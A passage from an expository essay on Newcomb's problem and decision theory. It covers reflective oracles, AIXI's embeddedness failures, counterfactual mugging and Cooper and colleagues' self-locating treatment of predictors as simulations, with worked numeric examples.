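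In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result about shared code. They compare the total length of separate programs for the agent and its environment with the length of a single program for both. In the example above, the agent takes 1,000 bits and an environment that runs it takes 1,030, but a single program for both still takes only about 1,030, which saves about 1,000 bits. They show that under every Solomonoff prior, this saving has no upper limit across possible pairs of agent and environment. The agent's beliefs about itself and about its surroundings are therefore never fully independent.

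This gives one-boxers only limited support. The proof uses a family of examples that its authors call contrived, and it doesn't show how often real predictors share code with the people they predict. An environment can also share code with an agent without running the agent, for instance if it contains a rival built from the same parts. A follower of EDT can treat such overlap as a reason to expect the forecast to match the choice, but a follower of CDT still needs to know whether the predictor runs a copy of the agent.

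The prior also depends on the universal computer used to measure the lengths, and Meulemans and colleagues concede that this choice is arbitrary. If that computer had a built-in command for looking up similar agents, the 40 bits in the table might shrink to 5. Statistics would then be favoured over simulation by 2^25, or about 34 million to one. So the problem with equal shares recurs, this time in the choice of programming language. This does limited harm to forecasting, because the upper bound on the agent's total prediction error grows only in proportion to the number of bits the true hypothesis takes. But that bound doesn't help a follower of CDT choose between two methods that make the same forecasts.

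### Hypotheses that contain the agent

So far, the agent has been able to work out what each hypothesis implies. An ideal Bayesian agent can't do this if one hypothesis is that the predictor runs the agent's own reasoning. To find the probability that the box is full, the agent must calculate the predictor's forecast. The forecast depends on what the agent will choose, which depends on the probability the agent is trying to find.

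Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, point out that two programs that each try to run the other will loop forever. They quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who observed that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while also playing against them. Even a machine with a device that solves the halting problem (whether a given program will ever finish) can predict every ordinary program but can't, in general, predict another machine with the same device.

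The best-known ideal Bayesian agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, fails in this way. Its hypotheses cover every environment that a computer could generate, but AIXI is harder to compute than any of those environments, as *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains. A predictor that runs AIXI is therefore missing from AIXI's hypotheses and has a prior of zero. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero, so AIXI would never consider the true explanation, however many correct forecasts it observed.

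Game theorists met this difficulty earlier. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever and learn about each other by Bayes' rule. A player's prior has a *grain of truth* if it gives positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use. If every player's prior has a grain of truth, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best strategies for players whose priors give positive probability to every strategy in the class.

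Leike and colleagues describe a small class of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. Whatever prior a player has over these strategies, the best reply is also in the class. But if you add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best reply may be outside the class.

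Adding the missing strategy doesn't solve the problem, because enlarging the class of strategies changes the players' beliefs and therefore their best replies. The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if we add to the agent's list of possible predictors one that runs the agent as it was before the addition. The agent now has different beliefs and may choose differently, but the added predictor still runs the earlier version.

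### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this circularity with an imaginary device called a *reflective oracle*. A program can query the oracle about whether some program, which may itself consult the oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than a number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

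This last provision prevents paradoxes. A program could query the oracle about whether its own output is more likely to be 1 than 0, and then output whichever is less likely according to the oracle. Any fixed answer would be false. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the provision allows a random answer in that case. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle can answer all such queries consistently.

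An agent can use the oracle to choose without running the predictor. It first rescales its payoffs, written u, to lie between 0 and 1. It then describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(u(one box) − u(both boxes) + 1) / 2

and asks whether this is greater than 1/2. If the answer is yes, it takes one box. For a follower of CDT who is sure of being real, one-boxing is worse by 1,000 dollars out of a possible 1,001,000. The probability is therefore 0.4995, the answer is no, and the agent takes both boxes. A predictor that asks the oracle about this agent learns as much and leaves the opaque box empty. If the agent instead used the EDT payoffs for a perfect predictor, the probability would be 0.999 and it would take one box. The oracle lets the agent consider a predictor that reasons about it, but has no bearing on which decision theory is right.

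Even with an oracle, the predictor can't reliably predict an agent that asks what the forecast is and does the opposite. The oracle's only consistent answers are then random, so the forecast is right half the time.

Leike and colleagues use this oracle to build a prior. Their hypotheses are all the environments that a program with access to the oracle could generate, and the agent can weight them by simplicity as before. Such a program can also compute the agent's combined forecast and best policy, so the hypotheses include predictors that run the agent itself, each with a positive prior. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), including two of the 2016 paper's three authors, supply a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They say that the 2016 paper concentrated on players who don't know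 the game, and didn't correctly formulate or prove a solution to that problem.

However, no ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues show that a program can produce a series of approximations that converge on one, but you never know when an approximation is good enough. They call their solution "purely theoretical", and *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of such problems, warns that agents built on reflective oracles still have major limitations.

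The oracle also adds an arbitrary element. Fallenstein and colleagues show that for each Nash equilibrium of a game, there is an oracle that leads the players to it. In the earlier case where a predictor follows the majority of three simulations, it is stable for every copy to take both boxes, or for every copy to take one box nearly always. Copies with the same priors could reach either outcome, depending on which oracle they share.

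The agents that Meulemans and colleagues design in their 2025 paper go further and predict their own actions along with everything else. To evaluate an act, such an agent updates its beliefs as if it had learned that it would perform that act, which is a form of EDT. Meulemans and colleagues argue that CDT treats a choice as an intervention from outside the world, and so suits only an agent that is outside the world it models. A follower of CDT can reply that the imagined intervention is a way to compare acts and doesn't imply that the agent is outside the world.

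Soares and Fallenstein describe a case that should also worry anyone who adopts this form of EDT. An agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who has read the agent's source code learns whether the scandal is real, and demands $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. An EDT agent that receives the demand takes paying as evidence that there is no scandal, so it pays. This policy loses $100.2 million on average, while always refusing loses $0.6 million.

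### Predictors that reward two-boxing

A prior can include every relevant hypothesis and still make an agent act badly. Leike and colleagues describe *dogmatic* priors, which make it very probable that any departure from some fixed policy will bring zero reward forever. In their example, two agents repeatedly show a coin, and the first wins whenever the coins match. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. Each could do better by changing its policy, but believes this would very probably end all its rewards, so it never tries and never learns that the belief is false. Meulemans and colleagues note that the problem may be worse for agents that treat their own acts as evidence, since departing from the policy can then itself be evidence of a bad world.

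In Newcomb's problem, the corresponding hypothesis is a perverse predictor that fills the opaque box for people it expects to take both. Its dependence d is negative, so it counts against one-boxing. Let g be your credence in an ordinary predictor and b your credence in a perverse one, and suppose that both have accuracy R and use a method that your decision theory takes into account. One-boxing is then better when

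(g − b) × (2R − 1) > K/M

If g and b are equal, the two hypotheses cancel exactly and you should take both boxes for the sure 1,000 dollars. But with the usual prizes and R = 0.9, one-boxing is better as soon as g exceeds b by more than 0.125 percentage points. If M were only ten times K, g would have to exceed b by more than 12.5 percentage points.

A simplicity prior barely favours either predictor, because their programs differ only in which forecast leads to a full box. One program might be one bit shorter, making it twice as probable, but which one is shorter depends on the choice of universal computer.

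Seeing one earlier player take one box and find it full does much more. That outcome is nine times as probable with an ordinary predictor as with a perverse one. If you started with equal credences, you should now be 90% confident that the predictor is ordinary, and one-boxing has the higher expected payoff, by 0.8 × 0.8 × 1,000,000 − 1,000, or 639,000 dollars. You need to know what the player found. A report that the predictor has always forecast correctly doesn't help, since a perverse predictor can forecast just as well.

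Even before a predictor has any record, motives can make one kind of predictor more probable than its opposite. Somebody who builds a Newcomb predictor has probably read about Newcomb's problem and will probably follow the published rule. Other predictors profit when agents have a particular disposition. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a blackmailer who reads an agent's source code and releases a computer virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay 100 million dollars to stop it. If the agent didn't pay, the virus would cost both of them at least 150 million. A follower of CDT pays once the virus is out, and so attracts the threat, while an agent that would refuse never faces it. The blackmailer has an obvious motive, but it is much harder to see why anyone would release a virus only against agents that refuse to pay.

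### Counterfactual mugging and Nomega

Perverse predictors cause more trouble for people who follow the policy that would have been best to choose in advance. In *counterfactual mugging*, a thought experiment discussed on LessWrong, a predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Omega tells you all this and shows you that the coin landed tails.

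Followers of CDT and EDT keep their money because they know they have already lost the coin toss. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so someone who follows FDT or the policy that looked best in advance pays.

One reply is to imagine another being, Nomega, that also tosses a fair coin and, if it lands heads, gives 10,000 dollars to anyone it predicts would refuse to pay Omega. A policy of paying Omega gains you 4,950 dollars on average when you meet Omega, but forgoes 5,000 dollars on average when you meet Nomega. If you are equally likely to meet either, refusing is therefore the better policy. Paying is better only if you are at least about 1% more likely to meet Omega than Nomega.

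You have met Omega and have no evidence that Nomega exists, but whether you may use this evidence depends on the moment from which you judge the policy. If you judge it from just before the toss, when you already know about Omega, Nomega's probability is tiny by comparison and you should pay. If you judge it from before you had learned of either being, meeting Omega can't count in Omega's favour, because your policy also affects what Nomega does in worlds where Omega never appears. You would then need some earlier reason to expect beings like Omega to be more common than beings like Nomega.

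A distant being that rewards people for taking both of this predictor's boxes would raise the same difficulty for one-boxers, but someone who chooses by their present beliefs can nearly always ignore it. If you give such a being one chance in 10,000 of existing and paying you $1,000,000, it reduces the lead of one-boxing by at most $100. That lead is already $639,000 after a single player has taken one box and found it full.

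## Can any predictor be treated as if it ran simulations of you?

Self-locating belief gives a follower of CDT a reason to take one box, but only if the predictor might be running a copy of them. Cooper and colleagues ask whether the same reasoning can work for other predictors if the agent treats them as if they ran simulations, no matter how they really make their forecasts.

One argument for treating any predictor as if it simulated you is that whether something counts as a copy of you may depend on how it behaves, not on how it works inside. If a forecast is certain to match your choice, perhaps you should treat it as an exact copy of you. You would then give some credence to being "an entity in Newcomb's Demon's mind", even if the demon (the predictor) simulates nobody.

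### Taylor's result for real copies

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proved a related result for predictors that do run copies. She showed that a thirder who follows CDT can always accept the policy that looks best in advance. In the title of her post, *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, UDT is updateless decision theory, whose followers adopt that policy, and SIA is the self-indication assumption, another name for thirding. Commenters pointed out that Piccione and Rubinstein had published much the same result in 1997.

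Taylor notes that her model also covers counterfactual mugging, if Omega predicts by simulation. Suppose that after heads, Omega simulates you and shows the simulated you a coin that landed tails. If you see tails, you are equally likely to be the real agent after tails or the simulated one after heads. Paying costs $100 in the first case and earns the real agent $10,000 in the second, so the expected gain is

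0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars

The policy of paying is worth the same amount before the toss. A follower of CDT who accepts that they might be simulated and wants the real agent to have the money should therefore pay.

In a comment on the post, Caspar Oesterheld suggested that agents identify with everything in the world that is perfectly correlated with them. The 2024 paper, which he co-wrote, extends this idea to things only partly correlated with the agent.

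### The dependence function

Suppose your policy is to do some act with probability p. Let F(p) be the probability that another party, such as a predictor, then acts in the corresponding way. Cooper and colleagues call F the *dependence function*. In Newcomb's problem, p is your probability of taking one box and F(p) is the probability that the predictor fills the opaque box.

If the predictor runs one faithful simulation, F(p) = p. If it is right 75% of the time, F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p. If its forecast does not depend on you, F(p) is the same for every p.

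When F is a rising straight line, an agent can easily treat the other party as running simulations. For example, the predictor that is right 75% of the time behaves exactly like the one that tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate you. Other functions take more work to interpret this way, as Cooper and colleagues illustrate with a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### The twins

Dorothea and her identical twin, Theodora, have robbed a bank. Each can cooperate by refusing to testify against the other, or defect by testifying. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories, and she faces the choice on two separate wakings. She counts as cooperating only if she refuses to testify both times. Dorothea's payoffs are:

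| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Defecting is worth 2 more to Dorothea whatever Theodora does, so a follower of plain CDT defects. But Dorothea thinks that Theodora reasons much as she does, though less decisively. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each waking with probability

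F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This rises from 1/6 when p is 0 to 5/6 when p is 1.

Nobody in the story simulates anybody. But suppose that on each waking Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea, did what the majority did with probability 5/6, and did the opposite with probability 1/6. At least two of the three simulations would cooperate with probability 3p² − 2p³, so Theodora would cooperate with probability

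(5/6)(3p² − 2p³) + (1/6)(1 − 3p² + 2p³)

which simplifies to F(p). Dorothea can therefore reason as if Theodora ran these simulations. Two wakings with three simulations each make six simulated Dorotheas, and there is one real one. Thirding gives her a credence of 1/7 in being herself and 6/7 in being simulated.

If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her act matters only when the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Cooperating then raises the probability that Theodora cooperates on that waking from 1/6 to 5/6. This helps the real Dorothea only if Theodora also cooperates on the other waking, which has probability F(p), and it is then worth 3. The expected gain from cooperating is

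(6/7) × 2p(1 − p) × (2/3) × F(p) × 3 − (1/7) × 2

or (1/7) × (24p(1 − p)F(p) − 2).

CDT *permits* a policy if, when you expect to follow it, no other act looks better now than the ones it prescribes. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable. Dorothea's gain from cooperating is −2/7 whether she is certain she will defect or certain she will cooperate, so CDT permits defecting but not cooperating. It also permits any policy of randomising for which the gain is zero, because both acts then look equally good.

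| Probability of cooperating | Expected payoff, judged in advance | Does CDT permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

The permitted list includes both the best policy, cooperating about 88% of the time, and the worst, cooperating about 36% of the time.

### Why the number of simulations doesn't matter

Dorothea could instead have imagined that Theodora ran four simulations on each waking and ignored one of them at random. Dorothea's credence in being herself would then fall from 1/7 to 1/9, and each simulation would have only a three in four chance of counting. The gain from cooperating would be (1/9) × (24p(1 − p)F(p) − 2). This is zero at the same values of p as before, so CDT permits the same policies.

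Cooper and colleagues prove that this always happens. If some set of simulations reproduces F exactly, CDT with thirding permits a policy if and only if the expected payoff, judged in advance, doesn't slope upwards from that policy towards any act. The best policy always meets this condition, but so does any policy where the slope is zero, even the worst one. The permitted policies therefore depend on F and the payoffs, not on which simulations the agent imagines.

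The twins show why. Dorothea's expected payoff, judged in advance, is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)². Its slope is 24p(1 − p)F(p) − 2, the expression in brackets above. Each set of simulations divides this slope by a different positive number, so its sign stays the same.

### When no set of simulations fits

Some dependence functions don't match any finite set of simulations. Cooper and colleagues show that when there are two acts, F can match such a set only if it is a polynomial in p, meaning a sum of whole-number powers of p, each multiplied by a constant. Unless F is constant, it must also stay strictly between 0 and 1 whenever p does.

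The function F(p) = 4p(1 − p) breaks the second condition. It describes another party that never cooperates if you are certain to cooperate or certain to defect, but always cooperates if you toss a fair coin. Simulations couldn't produce this behaviour, because if you toss a coin, there is some chance that every simulation defects. The other party would then see exactly what it sees when you are certain to defect, so it wouldn't cooperate.

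A second version of the twins' story breaks the first condition. Dorothea now takes a drug that has a 20% chance of making her choose at random, so she actually cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She expects Theodora to cooperate on *both* wakings with this same probability, which means that on each waking

F(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1)

A square root of this kind isn't a polynomial, but the best policy is still easy to find. The expected payoff is 2 + (0.8p + 0.1), which is highest when Dorothea always tries to cooperate. Cooper and colleagues offer three ways to reconcile this policy with CDT.

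The first is to use simulations that only approximate F. Theodora runs N simulations on each waking and puts the fraction that cooperate into the formula in place of p. If three out of four cooperate, for example, she cooperates with probability √0.7, or 0.84. When p is 0.5, the true F is 0.7071. One simulation gives 0.632 on average, four give 0.690 and a hundred give 0.7065. This works for any continuous F, meaning one without sudden jumps. As N grows, the best policies for the approximate problems get arbitrarily close to the best policies for the real one. In the twins' case, once N is large enough, CDT permits only cooperating with probability 1.

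The choice of approximation matters, however, because adding tiny ripples to a function can leave it close to F while creating new flat places where CDT may permit bad policies. Cooper and colleagues show that badly chosen approximations can make almost any policy look acceptable in the limit. Their result guarantees only that the best policy remains acceptable whichever approximations are used.

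The second way uses the fact that a follower of CDT compares acts while holding the rest of their policy fixed. The simulations therefore need to reproduce F only near the policy that the agent expects to follow. If Dorothea expects to cooperate for certain, one simulation per waking is enough. Theodora cooperates with probability 0.949 if the simulation does, and with probability 0.527 if it defects. Dorothea's credence in being herself is then 1/3, and the gain from cooperating is

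(2/3) × 1.2 − (1/3) × 1.6 = 0.267

A different expected policy may require different simulations. Dorothea must therefore treat her policy as evidence about which simulations Theodora runs, but not as a cause of them. This method works whenever F is differentiable, meaning it has a definite slope at every point.

### Weights in place of simulations

The third way needs no simulations, but it requires F to be differentiable. Cooper and colleagues call it *Generalised Generalised Thirding* because it extends a rule called Generalised Thirding.

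Suppose that you shift your policy a small amount, ε, towards some act a. The other party's behaviour shifts too. The rule describes this shift with a weight ρ and a target τ(a):

change in F = ε × ρ × (τ(a) − F)

The target is how the other party would behave if you were in its position and chose *a*. The weight is how strongly its behaviour responds to yours. Your credence in being a particular party is proportional to its weight multiplied by the number of times you expect it to choose.

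When Dorothea is certain she will cooperate, F is 0.949. If Theodora's weight is 2, the target for defecting is 0.738. If the weight is 1, the target is 0.527, as in the model with one simulation. A larger weight with a target closer to F gives the same slope, so the agent can choose any weight large enough to keep the target between 0 and 1. Whenever a model with N simulations is available, a weight of N gives exactly the same beliefs.

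| Dorothea's method, if she expects to cooperate | Credence in being herself | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| N simulations per waking, with N large | 1/(2N + 1) | about 0.8/(2N + 1) |
| One simulation per waking, accurate near her policy | 1/3 | 0.267 |
| Weights of 1 for herself and 2 for Theodora | 1/5 | 0.16 |

Cooper and colleagues use a weight of 0.8 for Dorothea, which makes her credence in being herself 1/6. This seems to be a slip, because a weight that small would need a target of −0.1 to match the true slope. Correcting it doesn't change the recommendation, because the gain in every row is 0.8 (the slope of the expected payoff) divided by a positive number.

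CDT again permits exactly the policies at which the expected payoff doesn't slope upwards towards any act, whether we use the local simulations or the weights. These policies always include the best one.

### Bad policies that CDT permits

Dorothea's first problem shows that this guarantee may be of little use. If she starts out expecting to defect, she has no causal reason to change, even though cooperating 88% of the time would be better. The policy of cooperating 36% of the time is less of a worry because it is unstable. If she became slightly more likely to cooperate, cooperating would look better to her, and she would move towards 88%.

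*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) and *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describe the same weakness in games where a player forgets earlier moves. CDT permits every policy that satisfies the usual first-order conditions for a maximum, even if it isn't the best. The 2024 paper adds that EDT is stricter, and permits only the best policies if the player can't tell any of the occasions for choice apart.

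*CDT=EDT=UDT*, a post that builds on Taylor's result, attributes the problem to a lack of coordination. One reader thought this understated the theory's implausibility and gave a variant of the absent-minded driver as an example. In this variant, leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0 and driving past both is worth 2. The driver should obviously drive past both. But if he expects to leave at every exit, he is certain that he is at the first one. If he drove on this time, he would expect to leave at the second exit and get 0. CDT therefore permits him to keep leaving at the first exit for a payoff of 1.

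This difficulty doesn't arise in an ordinary Newcomb problem. If the accuracy is R for both one-boxers and two-boxers, and F is a straight line between those two cases, the slope of F is 2R − 1 everywhere. The expected payoff then also has the same slope for every p, so CDT permits only the best policy, unless the payoff's slope is zero. When F is curved, the agent has to choose among the permitted policies, most naturally by comparing their expected payoffs in advance. An agent that can do this could have found the best policy without any self-locating beliefs.

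### Sudden jumps and shared randomness

The methods fail more seriously when F isn't continuous. In Cooper and colleagues' example, a demon gives you a bottle of wine, which it poisoned yesterday if it predicted that you would drink with *any* probability above zero. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine −100 and not drinking 0, so the best policy is never to drink.

Suppose you expect to follow that policy. The wine is then safe, so if you are the real agent, drinking gains you 1. If you are somehow in the demon's position, nothing you do matters, because the real agent won't drink. Drinking therefore looks better, so CDT doesn't permit the best policy.

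No change to your self-locating beliefs can help if they meet two conditions. The first is that you give some credence to being any exact copy of you that might exist, and think that choosing an act makes that copy more likely to do it. The second is that you give no credence to situations that can't arise under your policy. These conditions are hard to reject. To fear the wine, you would have to believe that the bottle in front of you might be poisoned while being sure that you are someone whose wine the demon doesn't poison.

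A demon that relied on simulations couldn't make F jump in this way. If it ran 1,000 simulations and poisoned the wine if the agent drank in any of them, the best policy would be to drink with a probability of about 1 in 202,000, and CDT would permit it. But a demon that analyses source code could look for any line that might lead to drinking. So the approach can fail for one of the methods it was meant to cover.

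Nozick's rule against coin-tossing also makes F jump, because the box is full only if p is exactly 1. The methods above don't cover this case either, but a solution exists. Suppose you expect to take one box, and you give more than 1/1,001 credence to being in the predictor's position, where you think your act would decide the forecast. Then you have no reason to change your mind.

Another limit is that Cooper and colleagues assume the agent and the other parties randomise independently. Suppose you can pay 1 dollar for one of two boxes, or buy neither. A predictor simulates you and puts 3 dollars in the box that the simulation doesn't buy, or in a random box if the simulation buys neither. If you and the simulation toss separate coins, you do best by buying a box at random, for an average profit of 50 cents. If you share a coin, any box you buy is empty, so the best policy is to buy neither.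 But when you expect to buy neither, each box has an even chance of containing 3 dollars, so CDT favours buying one for an expected profit of 50 cents and doesn't permit the best policy.

### Credible or merely convenient?

One point in favour of these beliefs is that Cooper and colleagues don't let them depend on the payoffs. Dorothea can't decide that she is probably simulated *because* this would make cooperation look good. They write that their aim is to find beliefs that justify good policies, not just to find the policies. They also require only that the beliefs be correct in the respects that matter to the choice.

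Yet the beliefs have no definite strength, because nothing in Dorothea's situation favours a credence of 1/3 in being herself over 1/5 or almost zero. The number of simulations is a fact she could be right or wrong about only if the predictor really runs them; otherwise it is just a choice of how to describe a slope.

The beliefs can also conflict with what the agent sees, for instance if the twins wear shoes of different colours. Cooper and colleagues deliberately allow her to give credence to being someone with different observations, because CDT might otherwise not permit the best policy. That is a reason to want the belief, not evidence that it is true. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* suggests that beliefs about who you are may rest on basic principles of evidence, which would make their effect on your payoffs irrelevant.

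The strongest objection from a follower of CDT is that the method applies too widely. Cooper and colleagues leave open why the other party's behaviour depends on yours, and they judge policies as EDT does. Consider a statistical predictor that is right 70% of the time, and suppose you regard your policy as evidence about its forecast, so that F(p) = 0.3 + 0.4p. You could treat it as running one simulation and doing the opposite 30% of the time. With a credence of 0.5 in being the simulation, one-boxing is better by

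0.5 × 0.4 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 199,500 dollars

This reverses Neal's advice about statistical predictors, even though the predictor may have used only census records. In the smoking case without a craving, Susan could likewise treat the lesion as a simulation of herself that decides whether she gets cancer, and so give up smoking. A follower of CDT who accepts these conclusions in effect follows EDT's advice. The beliefs look merely convenient, because neither a table of averages nor a lesion does anything like the agent's reasoning.

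Treating a predictor as if it ran simulations of you is more credible when it reliably works out your answer by analysing source code, since it's unclear how much of a computation must take place for you to be in it. A follower of CDT doesn't have to be sure that they are in the analysis, just as they needn't be sure that a simulation is conscious. Suppose the analysis is right 99% of the time and there is a 1% chance that its forecast counts as a copy of you. If you are then equally likely to be the copy or the original, one-boxing is better in expectation by 0.005 × 980,000 − 0.995 × 1,000, or 3,905 dollars.
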